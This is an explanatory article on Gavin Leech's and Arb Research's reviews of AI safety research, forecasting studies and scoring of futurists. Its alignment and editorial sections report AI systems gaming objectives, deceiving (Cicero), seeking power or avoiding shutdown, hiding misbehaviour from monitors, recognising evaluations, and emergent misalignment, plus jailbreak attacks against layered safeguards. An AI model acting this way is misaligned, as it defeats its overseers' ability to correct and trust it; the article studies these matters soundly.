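# Gavin Leech's reviews of AI safety research, forecasting and AI progress

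## Who Gavin Leech is and what Arb Research does

Gavin Leech is a researcher and blogger who co-founded Arb Research, a small consultancy that answers clients' questions about AI, forecasting and other scientific subjects. Leech posts on the forum LessWrong as "technicalities" and is best known for the "shallow reviews", a list of who is working on what in technical AI safety, published annually since 2023. Leech has also worked on scoring forecasters and futurists, steering language models, and studying how far test scores overstate AI progress. Leech did nearly all of this work with co-authors.

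Leech came to AI through statistics and software. According to Leech's CV, Leech studied economics and philosophy, worked on official statistics at the Scottish Government, held several programming jobs, and then worked in data science at the insurer AXA from 2016 to 2019, building models for pricing, medical risk and image recognition. Leech then did a PhD in AI at the University of Bristol, which the CV dates from 2020 to 2024. The page *PhD* on Leech's personal website counts from 2019, including a year of compulsory classes and a year off.

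Leech planned to work on AI safety but worked mostly on Covid epidemiology, methods of approximate statistical inference, and metascience, the study of how science works and fails. Leech co-wrote papers on government measures against Covid and on mask wearing, and helped collect psychology findings that had failed to replicate. Leech says the thesis contains some safety work "if you squint". The clearest example came from the first AI Safety Camp, a programme that introduces people to safety research, where Leech's team built test environments for inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system infers a goal from behaviour. A DeepMind team later reused these environments. Leech therefore trained mainly as a generalist who checks other people's evidence.

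### Arb and its clients

Leech and Misha Yagudin founded Arb in 2021, during Leech's year off from his doctorate, and they run it together. In *misha yagudin*, Yagudin also mentions co-running a team called Samotsvety Forecasting. Arb reported that its work in its first six months included vaccine strategy, AI risk, economics and grantmaking, in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for a movement that seeks the most effective ways of doing good. The clients in Leech's CV include the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, the think tank Institute for Progress, and Schmidt Futures, a philanthropic venture of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt.

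Arb is small. In 2025 it completed 37 projects with the equivalent of 4.8 full-time staff, according to the copy of its own work page in Longterm Wiki's *Arb Research Work Portfolio*. The same entry credits 27 people by first name, so most of them must have worked part-time or on single projects. Most of the year's output was private, so outsiders can judge Arb only on a minority of its work.

One of Arb's main products is the commissioned evidence review. A client brings a question that bears on a decision, and the researchers find the relevant studies, check how good they are, and write up what the evidence supports and how strongly. The questions in Leech's CV range from where best to hold a vaccine trial to whether Isaac Asimov was good at predicting the future. An academic review may use the same methods, but Arb's clients usually choose the question and may keep the findings private.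 The Institute for Progress published one review, on how far policymakers can trust forecasters. Leech notes in *Can policymakers trust forecasters?* that most of its value is in the linked material, including a literature review that compares the forecasting methods pair by pair. Arb says it takes only work it thinks is important, and its work page names the client beside each project, so readers of the public ones can see who paid.

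### Technical AI safety and the demand for a map

Technical AI safety is technical work meant to prevent AI systems from having large unintended harmful effects. It includes tools for working out what a neural network computes internally and methods of training a model to do what its user intends. It excludes policy and activism. The field is most naturally described in terms of research agendas, which are lines of work with shared methods, aims or leaders, often spread over several papers and organisations.

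AI safety research agendas are hard for outsiders to count. Leech, Garfinkel and colleagues (2024), in *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right*, note that alignment researchers divide up and name their problem differently and dispute one another's hypotheses. Two groups can therefore do similar work under different labels. A funder who doesn't see this may pay for the same work twice, or miss work that hardly anyone is doing. Newcomers have a more basic problem, which is finding out what there is to join. Leech recommends the shallow review as an "onboarding / sensemaking resource" on Manifund, where individual "regrantors" direct charitable money to projects they choose.

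Arb's other work uses three more terms. A superforecaster is a person selected for an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments. A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks that researchers use to compare AI models. Contamination occurs when test questions, or close equivalents, appear in a model's training data and inflate its score.

### Ten Hard Problems

*Ten Hard Problems* covers AI as a whole, so it is much broader than the shallow reviews. It is also the clearest public example of Arb working to a funder's brief. It grew out of AI2050, a five-year, $125 million programme of Eric and Wendy Schmidt. The programme asks people to imagine that it is 2050 and AI has been hugely beneficial, and then to say which problems someone must have solved. Eric Schmidt and the technologist James Manyika supplied the list of ten, and a Schmidt fund paid for part of the review. In *Working List of Hard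 Problems in AI*, Manyika does not claim that the list is complete or final, and he defines "solve" loosely enough to include staying well ahead of a problem as AI advances.

Simson Garfinkel, a computer scientist then at BasisTech, wrote the introduction and conclusion. Leech, Yagudin, Alexander Briand and Aleksandr Zhuravlev, all of Arb, wrote the analysis of the individual problems, with Garfinkel as editor. For each problem they outline the area, pick out significant work, mainly from 2017 to 2022, and suggest ways forward.

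| Problem | What the review examines | A point it makes |
|---|---|---|
| 1. General capabilities | Whether deep learning can keep improving, and what it still lacks | Faster progress here leaves less time for the other problems |
| 2. Assured performance | Worst-case behaviour: security, monitoring, robustness, formal proof | Proof methods reach only networks of about 100,000 neurons |
| 3. Alignment with human goals | Flawed objectives and goals that nobody specified | Feedback can reward a system for merely appearing safe |
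| 4. Great applications | Science, energy, software, medicine | One study of 62 Covid imaging models found none fit for clinical use |
| 5. Economic disruption | Growth, jobs, possible policies | The classic automation studies did not foresee AI-made commercial art |
| 6. Participation | Who builds AI, within and between countries | 59% of leading researchers work in the United States |
| 7. Responsible deployment | Data labour, emissions, bias, privacy, ethical principles | Most statements of principle lack a plan for carrying them out |
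| 8. Geopolitics | Military AI, trade, rivalry between states | "Arms race" is a poor description, since few of the capabilities are purely military |
| 9. Governance | Regulation, standards, control of advanced chips | Regulators must act before they can know a technology's effects |
| 10. Human meaning | What people lose if machines do their work better | Human chess still draws far larger audiences than machine chess |

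The breadth is useful when one problem helps explain another. When Leech and colleagues compared published AI principles against all ten problems, they found that the documents written by industry entirely omitted the coming shock to the labour market and the regulation of AI. A reviewer concerned only with ethics, or only with economics, could easily have missed that. The breadth also supports their judgement that an extra researcher probably does more good outside capabilities and applications, which they call the accelerator pedal, because those areas already attract the most money and research.

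The paper covers whole disciplines in only a few pages each. Its literature search was limited to English, which weakens the parts on geopolitics and global participation, since much of that material concerns China. The search stopped in January 2023, and only the material on capabilities was substantially updated later. That update includes a rough estimate that memorisation accounts for 20 to 60% of performance on most tasks, based on how much worse language models do on problems constructed to be new. Leech and colleagues warned that many of their claims about AI's limits might stop being true within a year or two, and some have. For example, they wrote that most systems completely lacked long time horizons and hierarchical planning, but by late 2026 AI agents were often finishing software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

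It is also unclear whether the field really divides into these ten parts, which rest on Schmidt and Manyika's judgement. The team tried to check the division independently by using software to cluster the topics of conference workshops from 2017 to 2023, but conceded that this gave only weak evidence because the workshops were mostly technical.

In the closing discussion, Garfinkel asks whether the ten problems are "wicked problems", a term from social planning for problems that by their nature have no solution, because they entangle facts and values and nobody can say when they are finished. Garfinkel answers that suitably precise versions are not wicked. The argument is convincing for capabilities and applications, the two problems that need the least help, because people can test whether a proposed solution works. But for alignment and problems six to nine, Garfinkel grants that nobody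 can say when they are finished and that purported solutions can't be tested.

### Aligning system goals with human goals

The review's alignment section first distinguishes alignment, which is about competent systems that pursue the wrong thing, from assurance, which is about harm from incompetent systems. Since people disagree about values, Leech and colleagues take a modest target, intent alignment, meaning a system that at least tries to do what its user intends. They split this into outer alignment, which requires that the objective developers give the system captures what matters, and objective robustness, which requires that the system infers the intention correctly in conditions very unlike its training.

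The first obstacle is specification gaming, where a system scores well on the stated objective but defeats its purpose. People do this too. When British hospitals had to see every emergency patient within four hours of arrival, ambulances queued outside so that the clock would not start. In 2017 OpenAI trained a robot to grasp a ball, with people judging its attempts from one fixed viewpoint. The robot learned to put its hand between the camera and the ball, which was easier than grasping it and looked the same to the judges. Developers can patch each loophole by adding detail to the objective, but they can never finish, because human preferences are too numerous and depend too much on context.

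A second difficulty is that goals can emerge without anyone specifying them. Gaining resources and avoiding shutdown help with almost any aim, so a capable planner may seek both. Leech and colleagues cite a theorem that optimal and near-optimal policies tend to seek power under fairly general conditions. The theorem is limited evidence about trained networks, which may be far from optimal. They also cite Cicero, which played the board game Diplomacy at human level and used deception despite being trained for honesty.

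These worries all apply to the standard remedy, human feedback. People reward good outputs and penalise bad ones, and because this takes an enormous number of judgements, developers train a second model to imitate the judges. The process can select only on what the judges see. If a system plans well enough to detect monitoring, a penalty for misbehaviour teaches it either to behave or to hide the misbehaviour, and the judges cannot tell which. Harsher penalties make this worse, because the misbehaviour that survives them is slower to appear and harder to see. This reasoning is sound, but it doesn't establish how often training produces such a system. That is an empirical question, and in 2024 the review had only rudimentary examples to cite.

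Proposed solutions include handing parts of alignment research to AI systems, as Jan Leike suggested while at OpenAI, and building tools that draw out what a model internally represents, an idea from the researcher Paul Christiano. Even a method that worked would need to be cheap enough for a huge variety of developers to adopt. Leech and colleagues cover current approaches briefly and refer readers to their own informal review for more. The shallow reviews catalogue those approaches.

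### Ties that bear on independence

Leech works in the field that the reviews describe. Since 2022, Leech has been an associate of the Alignment of Complex Systems group at Charles University in Prague, which does the kind of research the reviews list. From 2023 to 2024, Leech assessed applicants for a PhD fellowship from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology.

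Leech has received grants from organisations that Arb has worked with. Open Philanthropy, an Arb client, gave Leech an early-career award in 2022, and Emergent Ventures, a grant programme that Arb has also worked with, gave Leech a personal grant in 2021. As a regrantor on Manifund, Leech fully funded a new edition of the shallow review, declaring a conflict of interest from having run past editions and stating that neither Leech nor Arb would take any of the money. That removes the financial motive, but someone who had run the series still decided that it deserved funding.

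The ties are closest where Arb evaluates particular people or programmes. Leech took part in the first AI Safety Camp and vetted applicants for it from 2018 to 2022, and the EA Forum's *Arb* page lists the firm's January 2024 impact assessment of the camp. Arb has also compared top forecasters with domain experts. Yagudin helps run a forecasting team, and Leech's CV describes Leech's forecasting as "above superforecaster level". These ties don't show that any finding is wrong, but they are a reason to give more weight to results that an outsider can recompute from published data than to those that depend on Arb's judgement.

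## How the annual reviews of AI safety research are made

The shallow reviews began in 2023, when Leech and a co-author who posts as Stag indexed every active AI safety agenda they could find. They reasoned that improving how a field divides its money and people requires knowing how it divides them now, and most existing maps were out of date. Stephen McAleese, David Mathers and a contributor who posts as jordine joined them for the 2024 edition. Arb ran the 2025 edition, and Tomáš Gavenčiak co-wrote it. The 2023 edition had listed him as a member of the Alignment of Complex Systems group, with which Leech is also associated. On Manifund, Leech credits "Stephen and the crew" with most of the work on past editions.

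The authors call the reviews "shallow" as a warning to readers, because they specialize in almost none of the agendas and spent little time on each. Each entry took them about an hour for *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024) and about two hours for Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025). The 2025 review covers roughly 70 agendas, so they spent about 140 hours reviewing a year of the whole field's work, not counting the time spent finding and sorting the papers.

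### Collecting and filtering links

In 2023 Leech included any work he had heard of, as long as at least one person had been doing it recently. In 2024 the team also searched conferences and the preprint server arXiv for work that never appears on LessWrong or its sister site, the Alignment Forum.

By the 2025 edition, which covers the twelve months to 30 November 2025, the search was systematic. The team collected every arXiv paper with "AI alignment", "AI safety" or "steerability" in its title or abstract, all papers by about 120 safety researchers, every Alignment Forum post, and every LessWrong post filed under AI. They added four people's published link collections, a year of Twitter posts and several conference pages.

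The team gathered the first 300 or so links by hand, then wrote a scraper that brought the total to about 3,300 candidates. A language model discarded those that looked irrelevant and assigned the others to provisional agendas. The model missed things systematically, so people went through all the remaining links and reclassified them. About 700 of the scraped links made it into the review, and the team added more by hand.

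People checked what the model kept, so a paper that it wrongly discarded could return only if someone already knew about it. The team made the filter conservative and published the candidate links with the code, so outsiders can look for what is missing. The *Methodology* page on the Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety website warns that omitting a paper or researcher is not strong evidence about their relevance.

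The reliance on public information probably matters more. The authors accept that their reviews are off by some unknown factor as a result, and that they mostly capture "legible work on legible problems", meaning problems someone can already write a paper on. The error is largest for early-stage ideas and for whatever the large AI companies do without publishing.

### Why the number of links does not measure growth

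The reviews contained about 200 links in 2023, 300 in 2024 and 800 in 2025. Arb Research explains the jump by saying, "We looked harder and the field has grown." The harder search seems to account for most of it. The team roughly estimates the field's growth at 20% a year. At that rate, the effort that found 300 links in 2024 would have found about 360 in 2025, and the other 440 or so would be due to the wider search.

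The count is also inexact, partly because a paper can appear under several agendas. The 57 outputs listed for red-teaming, in which researchers attack models to see how they fail, include two duplicates and a funder's description of the research it would like to pay for.

One commenter argued that the team shouldn't do the review at all, because its length fools people into thinking the field has made lots of progress. In the 2024 edition the authors disagreed, but they warned readers that the list was "an exercise in quantity" and that activity is not the same as progress. The commenter has a point, because the authors don't comment on quality and a long entry looks healthier than a short one. In 2025 sparse coding, which breaks a model's internal activity into readable features, had 44 outputs. The critiques listed beside them include a report by a Google DeepMind team that got negative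 results and decided to give the method lower priority. Readers who only count papers will miss this. The 2025 edition also has a "graveyard" of inactive agendas and a list of organisations with no public output that year, which makes failure a little easier to see.

### Sorting the agendas

The team defines "agenda" loosely, so the term covers both a tightly organised programme at Anthropic and the leaderless work of hundreds of people across the industry.

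In 2023 the authors arranged the agendas in four parts: understanding existing models, controlling them, making AI solve the problem, and theory. In 2025 they kept the last two but replaced "understanding" and "control" with black-box safety (a model's behaviour) and white-box safety (its internals). They also added top-level headings for tests of models, or "evals", because there were now so many, and for research that starts from the interaction of many agents.

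| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Links | About 200 | About 300 | About 800 |
| Main split | Understanding and control | Understanding and control | Black-box and white-box |
| Classification of each agenda | Five operational criteria, left unscored | Target case, broad approach, davidad's problems | As in 2024 |
| Money | Rough resources, often for a whole organisation | Publicly announced funding | Mostly just the funders' names |
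| Estimated size of prosaic or iterative alignment | About 1,000 full-time equivalents | 1,000+ | Over 500 |

The new split is probably easier to apply, since a paper's method is usually clearer than its purpose. But it still fits some work badly. Unlearning, which tries to remove particular knowledge or abilities from a trained model, is listed under black-box safety, although the team labels several unlearning papers "mostly white-box".

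The authors had already questioned the whole structure in 2024, when they noticed that much of the most interesting work had ended up under "miscellaneous" and concluded that either their taxonomy was wrong or a tree was the wrong shape. They kept the tree in 2025 but let people and papers appear on several branches, so that any single bad placement does less damage. They also tried automated clustering and asked a language model to revise the taxonomy to fit the papers, but reported that neither worked well.

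### What an entry holds

A typical entry opens with a short summary and a theory of change, meaning the steps by which the work is supposed to make AI safer. Next come some of the people involved and an estimate of the agenda's size in full-time equivalents (FTEs), where one FTE is one person working full-time. The entry then lists outputs, critiques and funders. For example, the 2025 entry on unlearning gives an estimate of 10 to 50 FTEs, 18 outputs, and a critique arguing that existing tests of unlearning are inconclusive.

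In 2023 each entry also had a line for five criteria from the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky: trustworthy command, closure, operational security, commitment to the common good, and an "alignment mindset". Leech left them unscored as a reminder of how little researchers know about one another. The authors dropped the line in 2024 and added classifications they could attempt from published work.

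One of these is the target case, a term from the researcher Richard Ngo for how difficult alignment would have to be for the work to matter. Optimistic-case work assumes, for instance, that a model's written reasoning accurately shows how it reached its answer. Worst-case work should help even if models seek power and hide their reasoning.

The authors also guess which of 13 problems each agenda would help with if it succeeded, using a list by a researcher known as davidad. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Orthodox Problems* (2025) counts 29 agendas aimed at goals that generalise wrongly to new situations and 26 aimed at a superintelligence fooling its supervisors. It counts none that address the possibility that any plan good enough to solve alignment would be too complex for people to check. These counts are a limited guide for funders looking for gaps, because the list reflects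 one view of the field, as the page acknowledges, and each agenda counts once whether five people work on it or five hundred.

### One entry over three editions

The largest entry is a good test of how reliable the size estimates are. The 2023 review called it "prosaic alignment" and described it as nudging base models, which have only learned to predict text, by optimising their output. Training on human feedback is the best-known example. The review estimated that the work occupied about 1,000 full-time equivalents. The reviewers also had to supply the theory of change themselves. They listed its assumptions as smooth progress, dangerous capabilities being harder to achieve than alignment, and models being unable to deceive people easily without practice. Leech remarked that none of the companies listed had stated this case.

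In 2024 the authors renamed the work "iterative alignment" because they thought people should be able to endorse the name of what they do. They estimated it at 1,000+ that year. The 2025 estimate was over 500 "in some sense".

"1,000+" and "over 500" are both minimums, and a true figure of 1,500 would be consistent with both, so these figures don't show that up to half the people left in a year. A loss that large is very unlikely in a field that the team thinks is growing. The estimates also depend on whom the team counts, because most of these people belong to the groups at AI companies that train models after the initial pretraining, and it is unclear how much of their ordinary product work counts as safety research.

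A funder can still use the estimates to see large differences in size between research areas. The 2025 edition lists over 500 FTEs on iterative alignment and between 1 and 10 on testing whether models can hide messages in their output, a gap that would remain even if the estimates were considerably wrong. The estimate for making open-weight models harder to misuse is 10 to 100 FTEs, which is too wide to show whether the area needs more people. None of the figures measures how much the next researcher would achieve.

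The funding information is weaker. In 2023 the authors often gave an organisation's whole budget, so the $5.3 million budget of Redwood Research, a safety non-profit, appears under two agendas. In 2024 they listed publicly announced grants, such as $74,000 for a small group called Simplex. They had hoped to show funders how much each area had already received, but found this hard, and in 2025 they stopped compiling the figures. Funders can now see who else funds an agenda, but seldom how much each gives.

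### Expert comment and correction

Ten friends who work in AI safety read the 2025 draft, which was about 80 pages long. The team then asked 50 technical researchers to quickly check the parts they knew best. When an agenda seemed to have produced nothing that year, the team usually also asked the people involved whether it had missed something.

Several of the researchers whom the authors thank for their help, such as Neel Nanda and Owain Evans, also appear in the entries. They know their own work well enough to catch factual errors about it, but are less likely to supply a good argument against it. The authors concede that their coverage of critiques is probably "severely lacking".

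These checks missed some invented references in the entry on AE Studio, a company that looks for promising but overlooked alignment ideas. Arb Research originally listed three outputs, one of them called "Learning Representations of Alignment", and a critique called "The 'Alignment Bonus' is a Dangerous Mirage". A commenter from AE Studio replied that the three links led to real work with different titles. The critique didn't seem to exist, and its web address was an obvious placeholder.

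This is hard to reconcile with the team's account of its methods. The team says it gave language models only one simple task at a time and closely watched the results. A reader who asked how much of the post was AI-assisted was told that people had written all of it. The models' tasks included extracting details of papers and final formatting, and a model could have garbled a real title at either step. But that doesn't explain a critique for which no paper exists, an error that anyone who clicked on the link would have caught.

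Arb Research has since corrected the entry, which now lists the three real titles, including *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap*, and no critique. The separate page on the Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety website, *The "Neglected Approaches" Approach*, lists the same three papers. The commenter also wondered how many other entries had the same fault. Correcting one entry doesn't show how many others are wrong, so anyone using the 2025 edition should open a link before citing it.

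### What the editorials conclude about safety

Leech adds an editorial to the list. The 2025 editorial was long enough to become a separate post, *AI in 2025* (2025), much of which is about capabilities.

Leech's judgement of the field's approach to safety has barely changed. In 2023 Leech described the de facto plan as throwing together a dozen techniques that work on systems below human level, and hoping. In 2025 Leech called it a stack of alignment and control techniques "everyone admits are individually weak". The evidence included "universal" attacks that worked about 90% of the time and broke every model. The models themselves weren't becoming much more resistant to attack, and the practical gains came from auxiliary models that screen inputs and outputs.

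A stack of weak methods can still be strong. Three layers that each miss 20% of attacks let only 0.8% through if they fail independently, but 20% if they all miss the same attacks. Leech complains that outsiders can't tell which is true of the companies' stacks, because the companies don't disclose what is in them. An outside tester whose attack fails doesn't know which layer stopped it, and researchers mostly study the methods one at a time. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, has made a start by testing a few hundred combinations, but these tests can't show how the companies' own combinations behave.

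This judgement still holds in late 2026, when methods for aligning and monitoring models remain imperfect.

Leech's other main conclusion is more hopeful. Researchers found that fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it deceptive, harmful and resistant to shutdown in general, an effect known as emergent misalignment. Leech calls the underlying correlation between bad behaviours in current models the great safety discovery of 2025. He considers it good news on balance, because if a model has learned to associate bad behaviours with one another, training against some of them should reduce the rest. As a possible example, he cites a study in which teaching models to be honest about silly errors also made them more honest about hidden objectives. Similarly, according to the title of a LessWrong post from January 2026, pretraining on data about aligned AI "dramatically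 reduces misalignment", even after later training.

The same correlation helps attackers and makes carelessness more harmful, since a little bad training can cause widespread bad behaviour. Leech calls this a massive security hole. Confirming that good behaviour has spread is also difficult when models can recognise a test. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised evaluations 58% of the time, against 22% for the earlier Opus 4.1. When Anthropic suppressed that recognition, the rate of misaligned behaviour in artificial scenarios rose from 0% to between 1% and 9%, though it stayed below that of earlier models. The optimistic reading therefore seems reasonable for current models, but the tests that support it probably make them look better behaved than they are.

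Leech declines to say whether 2025 made the world safer overall. Answering would require comparing the growth in dangerous capabilities with the combined effect of the best safety methods in use, and Leech says no such number is available.

### The 2026 edition

Coefficient Giving, the grantmaker formerly called Open Philanthropy, paid for the 2025 edition and also funds many of the agendas in it. Leech is funding the next edition through Manifund, and had earlier listed an interest there in funding things like the review "but better". Leech thinks enough has happened in 2026 to justify another edition, and mentions a return of theory, "legal alignment", and "voluntary alignment", which includes treating AI systems somewhat like people and making deals with them.

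Leech accepts that anyone can now have an AI system produce a rough version of the review, so the case for paying people depends on the taxonomy. The team tried automating the taxonomy in 2025, and Leech found the result "extremely lacklustre". He predicts that people will again have to do much of the rethinking by hand. The 2025 attempt is weak evidence about 2026, since the models have improved a great deal and the team was judging a rival to its own taxonomy. Leech says the experiment is worth repeating. The team also expects the field to eventually outgrow a list made by hand, even with help from language models, and has considered updating the list continuously instead of once a year.

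Other overviews of the field now exist, and Leech welcomes them but doesn't see them as replacements. The 2026 edition had not appeared by 5 December 2026, but this doesn't suggest a delay, because the 2025 edition covered work up to the end of November and came out in December.

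## How Arb scored forecasters, futurists and training programmes

The shallow reviews list research without rating it, but in other projects Arb has scored amateur forecasters, three science fiction writers and a training programme for safety researchers. In each case, the hardest part was finding a fair comparison for the score.

### The claim that superforecasters beat intelligence analysts

In the early 2010s IARPA, a research agency for US intelligence, ran a four-year forecasting tournament. One entrant, the Good Judgment Project, recruited thousands of volunteers and each year called the most accurate 2% "superforecasters". In November 2013 David Ignatius wrote in the *Washington Post* that the top forecasters had done about 30% better than the average for intelligence analysts who could read secret data. The figure spread widely, and many people took it as proof that talented generalists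 beat experts.

Open Philanthropy paid for a review of the evidence, which Leech and Yagudin (2022) published as *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*. They found that people usually justify the claim with an unpublished study by Seth Goldstein, who managed the tournament at IARPA, and his colleagues. Ignatius probably had a different source, since fewer than 20% of the study's 139 questions had closed when his column appeared. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, two senior staff members of the company Good Judgment, point this out in *Comparing superforecasting and the intelligence community*. Someone leaked early results to Ignatius, but it is unclear which results.

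Goldstein's team measured accuracy with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the probability a forecaster gives and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. An 80% forecast scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. The analysts scored 0.23 and the Good Judgment Project's best method scored 0.15, about 35% lower.

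However, the two groups combined their forecasts differently. The analysts bet against each other in a prediction market, and the market price served as their joint forecast. The volunteers entered probabilities in a survey, and an algorithm called All Surveys Logit pooled them. It took recent forecasts, gave more weight to people with better records, more expertise and certain psychometric profiles, and pushed the result towards 0% or 100%. The last step can help because each person knows only part of the evidence. If several people reach 70% for different reasons, their combined evidence may justify 85%.

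The 35% gap therefore reflects differences in both people and method. The volunteers also had a prediction market, which allows a fairer comparison. Leech and Yagudin reported in 2023 that the volunteers' market beat the analysts' by 10%, which wasn't statistically significant. The plain average of the volunteers' forecasts was notably worse than the analysts' market. Much of the volunteers' advantage thus seems to come from the algorithm, and the analysts might have gained just as much from it.

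The study did not test superforecasters separately either. Leech and Yagudin first wrote that it had, but corrected the post after a commenter pointed out that the algorithm had pooled a few dozen superforecasters with thousands of ordinary volunteers. Good Judgment later confirmed the commenter's point.

Good Judgment does have indirect evidence in the superforecasters' favour. In the tournament's fourth year, the superforecasters had their own market, and Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler report that its accuracy did not differ significantly from the algorithm's on the same questions. If the same had been true a year earlier, superforecasters would have beaten the analysts when both groups used markets. But this inference combines results from two different years, and the lack of a significant difference doesn't show that the superforecasters' market and the algorithm were equally accurate.

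It is also unclear whether the analysts were forecasting within their own expertise. Christian Ruhl, who co-wrote a white paper on geopolitical forecasting, noted that they chose their own questions, so a specialist in the Horn of Africa could have been betting on the rouble.

### What the other studies support

Leech and Yagudin spent about two person-weeks looking for further comparisons, including in niche markets on films and Supreme Court decisions, and found surprisingly few. The closest to a fair test compared experienced forecasters with health experts on 217 questions about infectious disease. The forecasters were 3% better than the expert average, and experts who also had forecasting experience did best. The experts had all volunteered to forecast, so they may have been better at it than most of their colleagues.

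It is also hard to score experts who don't give probabilities. Stastny and Lehner (2018), in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports*, took 99 forecasts from 41 intelligence reports and asked five other analysts to estimate the probabilities that the wording implied. They concluded that the US intelligence community's prediction market was more accurate than the reports. Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market*, disputed this. The five analysts had first given their own forecasts, and the accuracy of those forecasts had a correlation of 0.98 with the accuracy of the ones they extracted from the reports, so the study may have measured the analysts' skill more than the reports' accuracy.

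Leech also rechecked Philip Tetlock's 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*, which he and others remembered as showing that generalists match experts. The "dilettantes" in its main experiment were experts with PhDs forecasting outside their specialty.

Leech and Yagudin were 99% confident that top forecasters beat the public and 95% confident that they beat simple statistical models, but found no good evidence of a large advantage over experts. In their 2023 article, they nevertheless suggest that top forecasters have an advantage of 10% or more over experts without forecasting training. That seems too generous, because the differences in the two fairest comparisons were 3% and a statistically non-significant 10%.

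### Forecasts of AI progress

Leech and Yagudin also suggested, with only 40% confidence, that expertise might matter more in complex fields such as machine learning. Later forecasts of AI progress offer a test. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most. For example, superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies had passed that by July. AI experts did better but still underestimated progress, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

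This fits the suggestion about expertise, but it is weaker evidence than the number of missed forecasts makes it seem. Nearly all the questions depend on how fast AI improves, so anyone too cautious about that would miss most of them. The company leaders' success is also weaker evidence than it seems, because people who are always optimistic look prescient when progress is fast.

Experts also made some large errors. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate was that AI would first solve an open mathematical problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow.

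Not every group of forecasters did badly. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, the median respondent to one survey expected a score of 40% on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, and the actual score was 40.7%. But respondents to the same survey underestimated the score on a cybersecurity benchmark by 20 percentage points.

Todd blames his own errors partly on hedging between the slower trend before 2024 and the faster one after it, and superforecasters may have done the same. Leaning towards the long-run average is sensible on most geopolitical questions, but it leads to errors just after a trend has changed, when specialists are more likely to know whether the change will last. The results are therefore a good reason to consult specialists about AI, but they are weak evidence of who forecasts elections or wars better.

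AI systems have become serious competitors to human forecasters. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that ten professional forecasters led a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie.

### Scoring Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein

Tournament questions usually close within months, but many arguments about AI depend on much longer forecasts. Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, had argued that AI could make this century the most important in history. A common objection was that past thinkers were bad at predicting the distant future. *The track record of futurists seems fine* (Karnofsky, 2022) describes how he asked Arb to check this on the "Big Three" of mid-century science fiction: Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. They were a good choice because they had thought about technology but were famous for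 their stories, so he wasn't picking people because they had been right.

Arb collected 475 files covering about a third of the three authors' non-fiction, and ignored their fiction. It searched the text for predictions with pattern-matching software and by reading, and contractors helped to grade the hundreds it found. Arb judged whether each prediction came true and rated its difficulty from 1 to 5. A 1 was already general knowledge, a 2 was the expert consensus, a 3 was speculative but in line with existing trends, a 4 went beyond the trend or was oddly detailed, and a 5 was not based on any trend. Karnofsky then ignored the few predictions about events less than 30 years ahead. The project took about eight weeks, and Arb offered readers $5 for each spreadsheet cell they got it to correct.

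Asimov got about half of his predictions right, including some that Karnofsky found impressive, such as his 1964 prediction that people would use the screens of their phones to study documents and read passages from books. Clarke's hit rate was similar, but his successes were less striking and many of his predictions were hard to interpret. Heinlein got about 35% right, and some of those were safe predictions, such as that nobody would invent time travel. He also contradicted himself, predicting both that people would still be seeking a cure for the common cold and that medicine would have conquered it.

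Asimov's record of half right is well above chance, because most detailed guesses about life 50 years ahead are wrong. Random guessing would be right half the time only on evenly balanced yes-or-no questions. How far above chance his record is depends on the difficulty ratings, which are subjective. Karnofsky, for example, disagreed when Arb lowered the rating of one of Clarke's predictions to 3. The graders also knew what had happened, which can make a successful prediction look more obvious than it was.

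Karnofsky concluded that the three were mediocre but not hopeless. He argued that today's forecasts of transformative AI involve far more work than these casual remarks, and that people should take the forecasts seriously even if they are only as good as Asimov's or Heinlein's. The scores support his modest claim that long-range prediction isn't futile, but they give less support to any particular forecast about AI, because a hit rate averaged over many small claims doesn't show which ones to believe.

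The three writers gave no probabilities, so nobody can calculate Brier scores for them. A hit rate is simpler, but it depends heavily on how the grader treats ambiguous cases. Suppose an author made 100 predictions, of which 36 were right, 24 wrong and 40 too vague to judge. Excluding the vague ones gives a hit rate of 36 out of 60, or 60%. Counting them as wrong gives 36%, and counting them as right gives 76%.

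### Luu's criticism

A few months later, the programmer and blogger Dan Luu published a much harsher assessment, *Futurist predictions*, in which he graded people from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists. None of those he could score got more than 10% right. Ray Kurzweil, who claims 86% accuracy, got 7%. Luu found that the futurists typically applied one or two big ideas, such as exponential growth, to subjects they understood only superficially, and seldom examined their past errors. The accurate predictors he found elsewhere, such as the engineer Steve Yegge, knew their subjects in depth.

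Luu did not regrade Asimov, Clarke or Heinlein, so his results don't contradict Arb's figures. He directly criticises Karnofsky's verdict on Kurzweil, whose record Karnofsky had called somewhere between mediocre and fine based on two earlier assessments. Those assessments classed some predictions as "weakly true", and Karnofsky counted these as successes. Luu calls this rounding up, because a prediction that is only weakly true is false as written.

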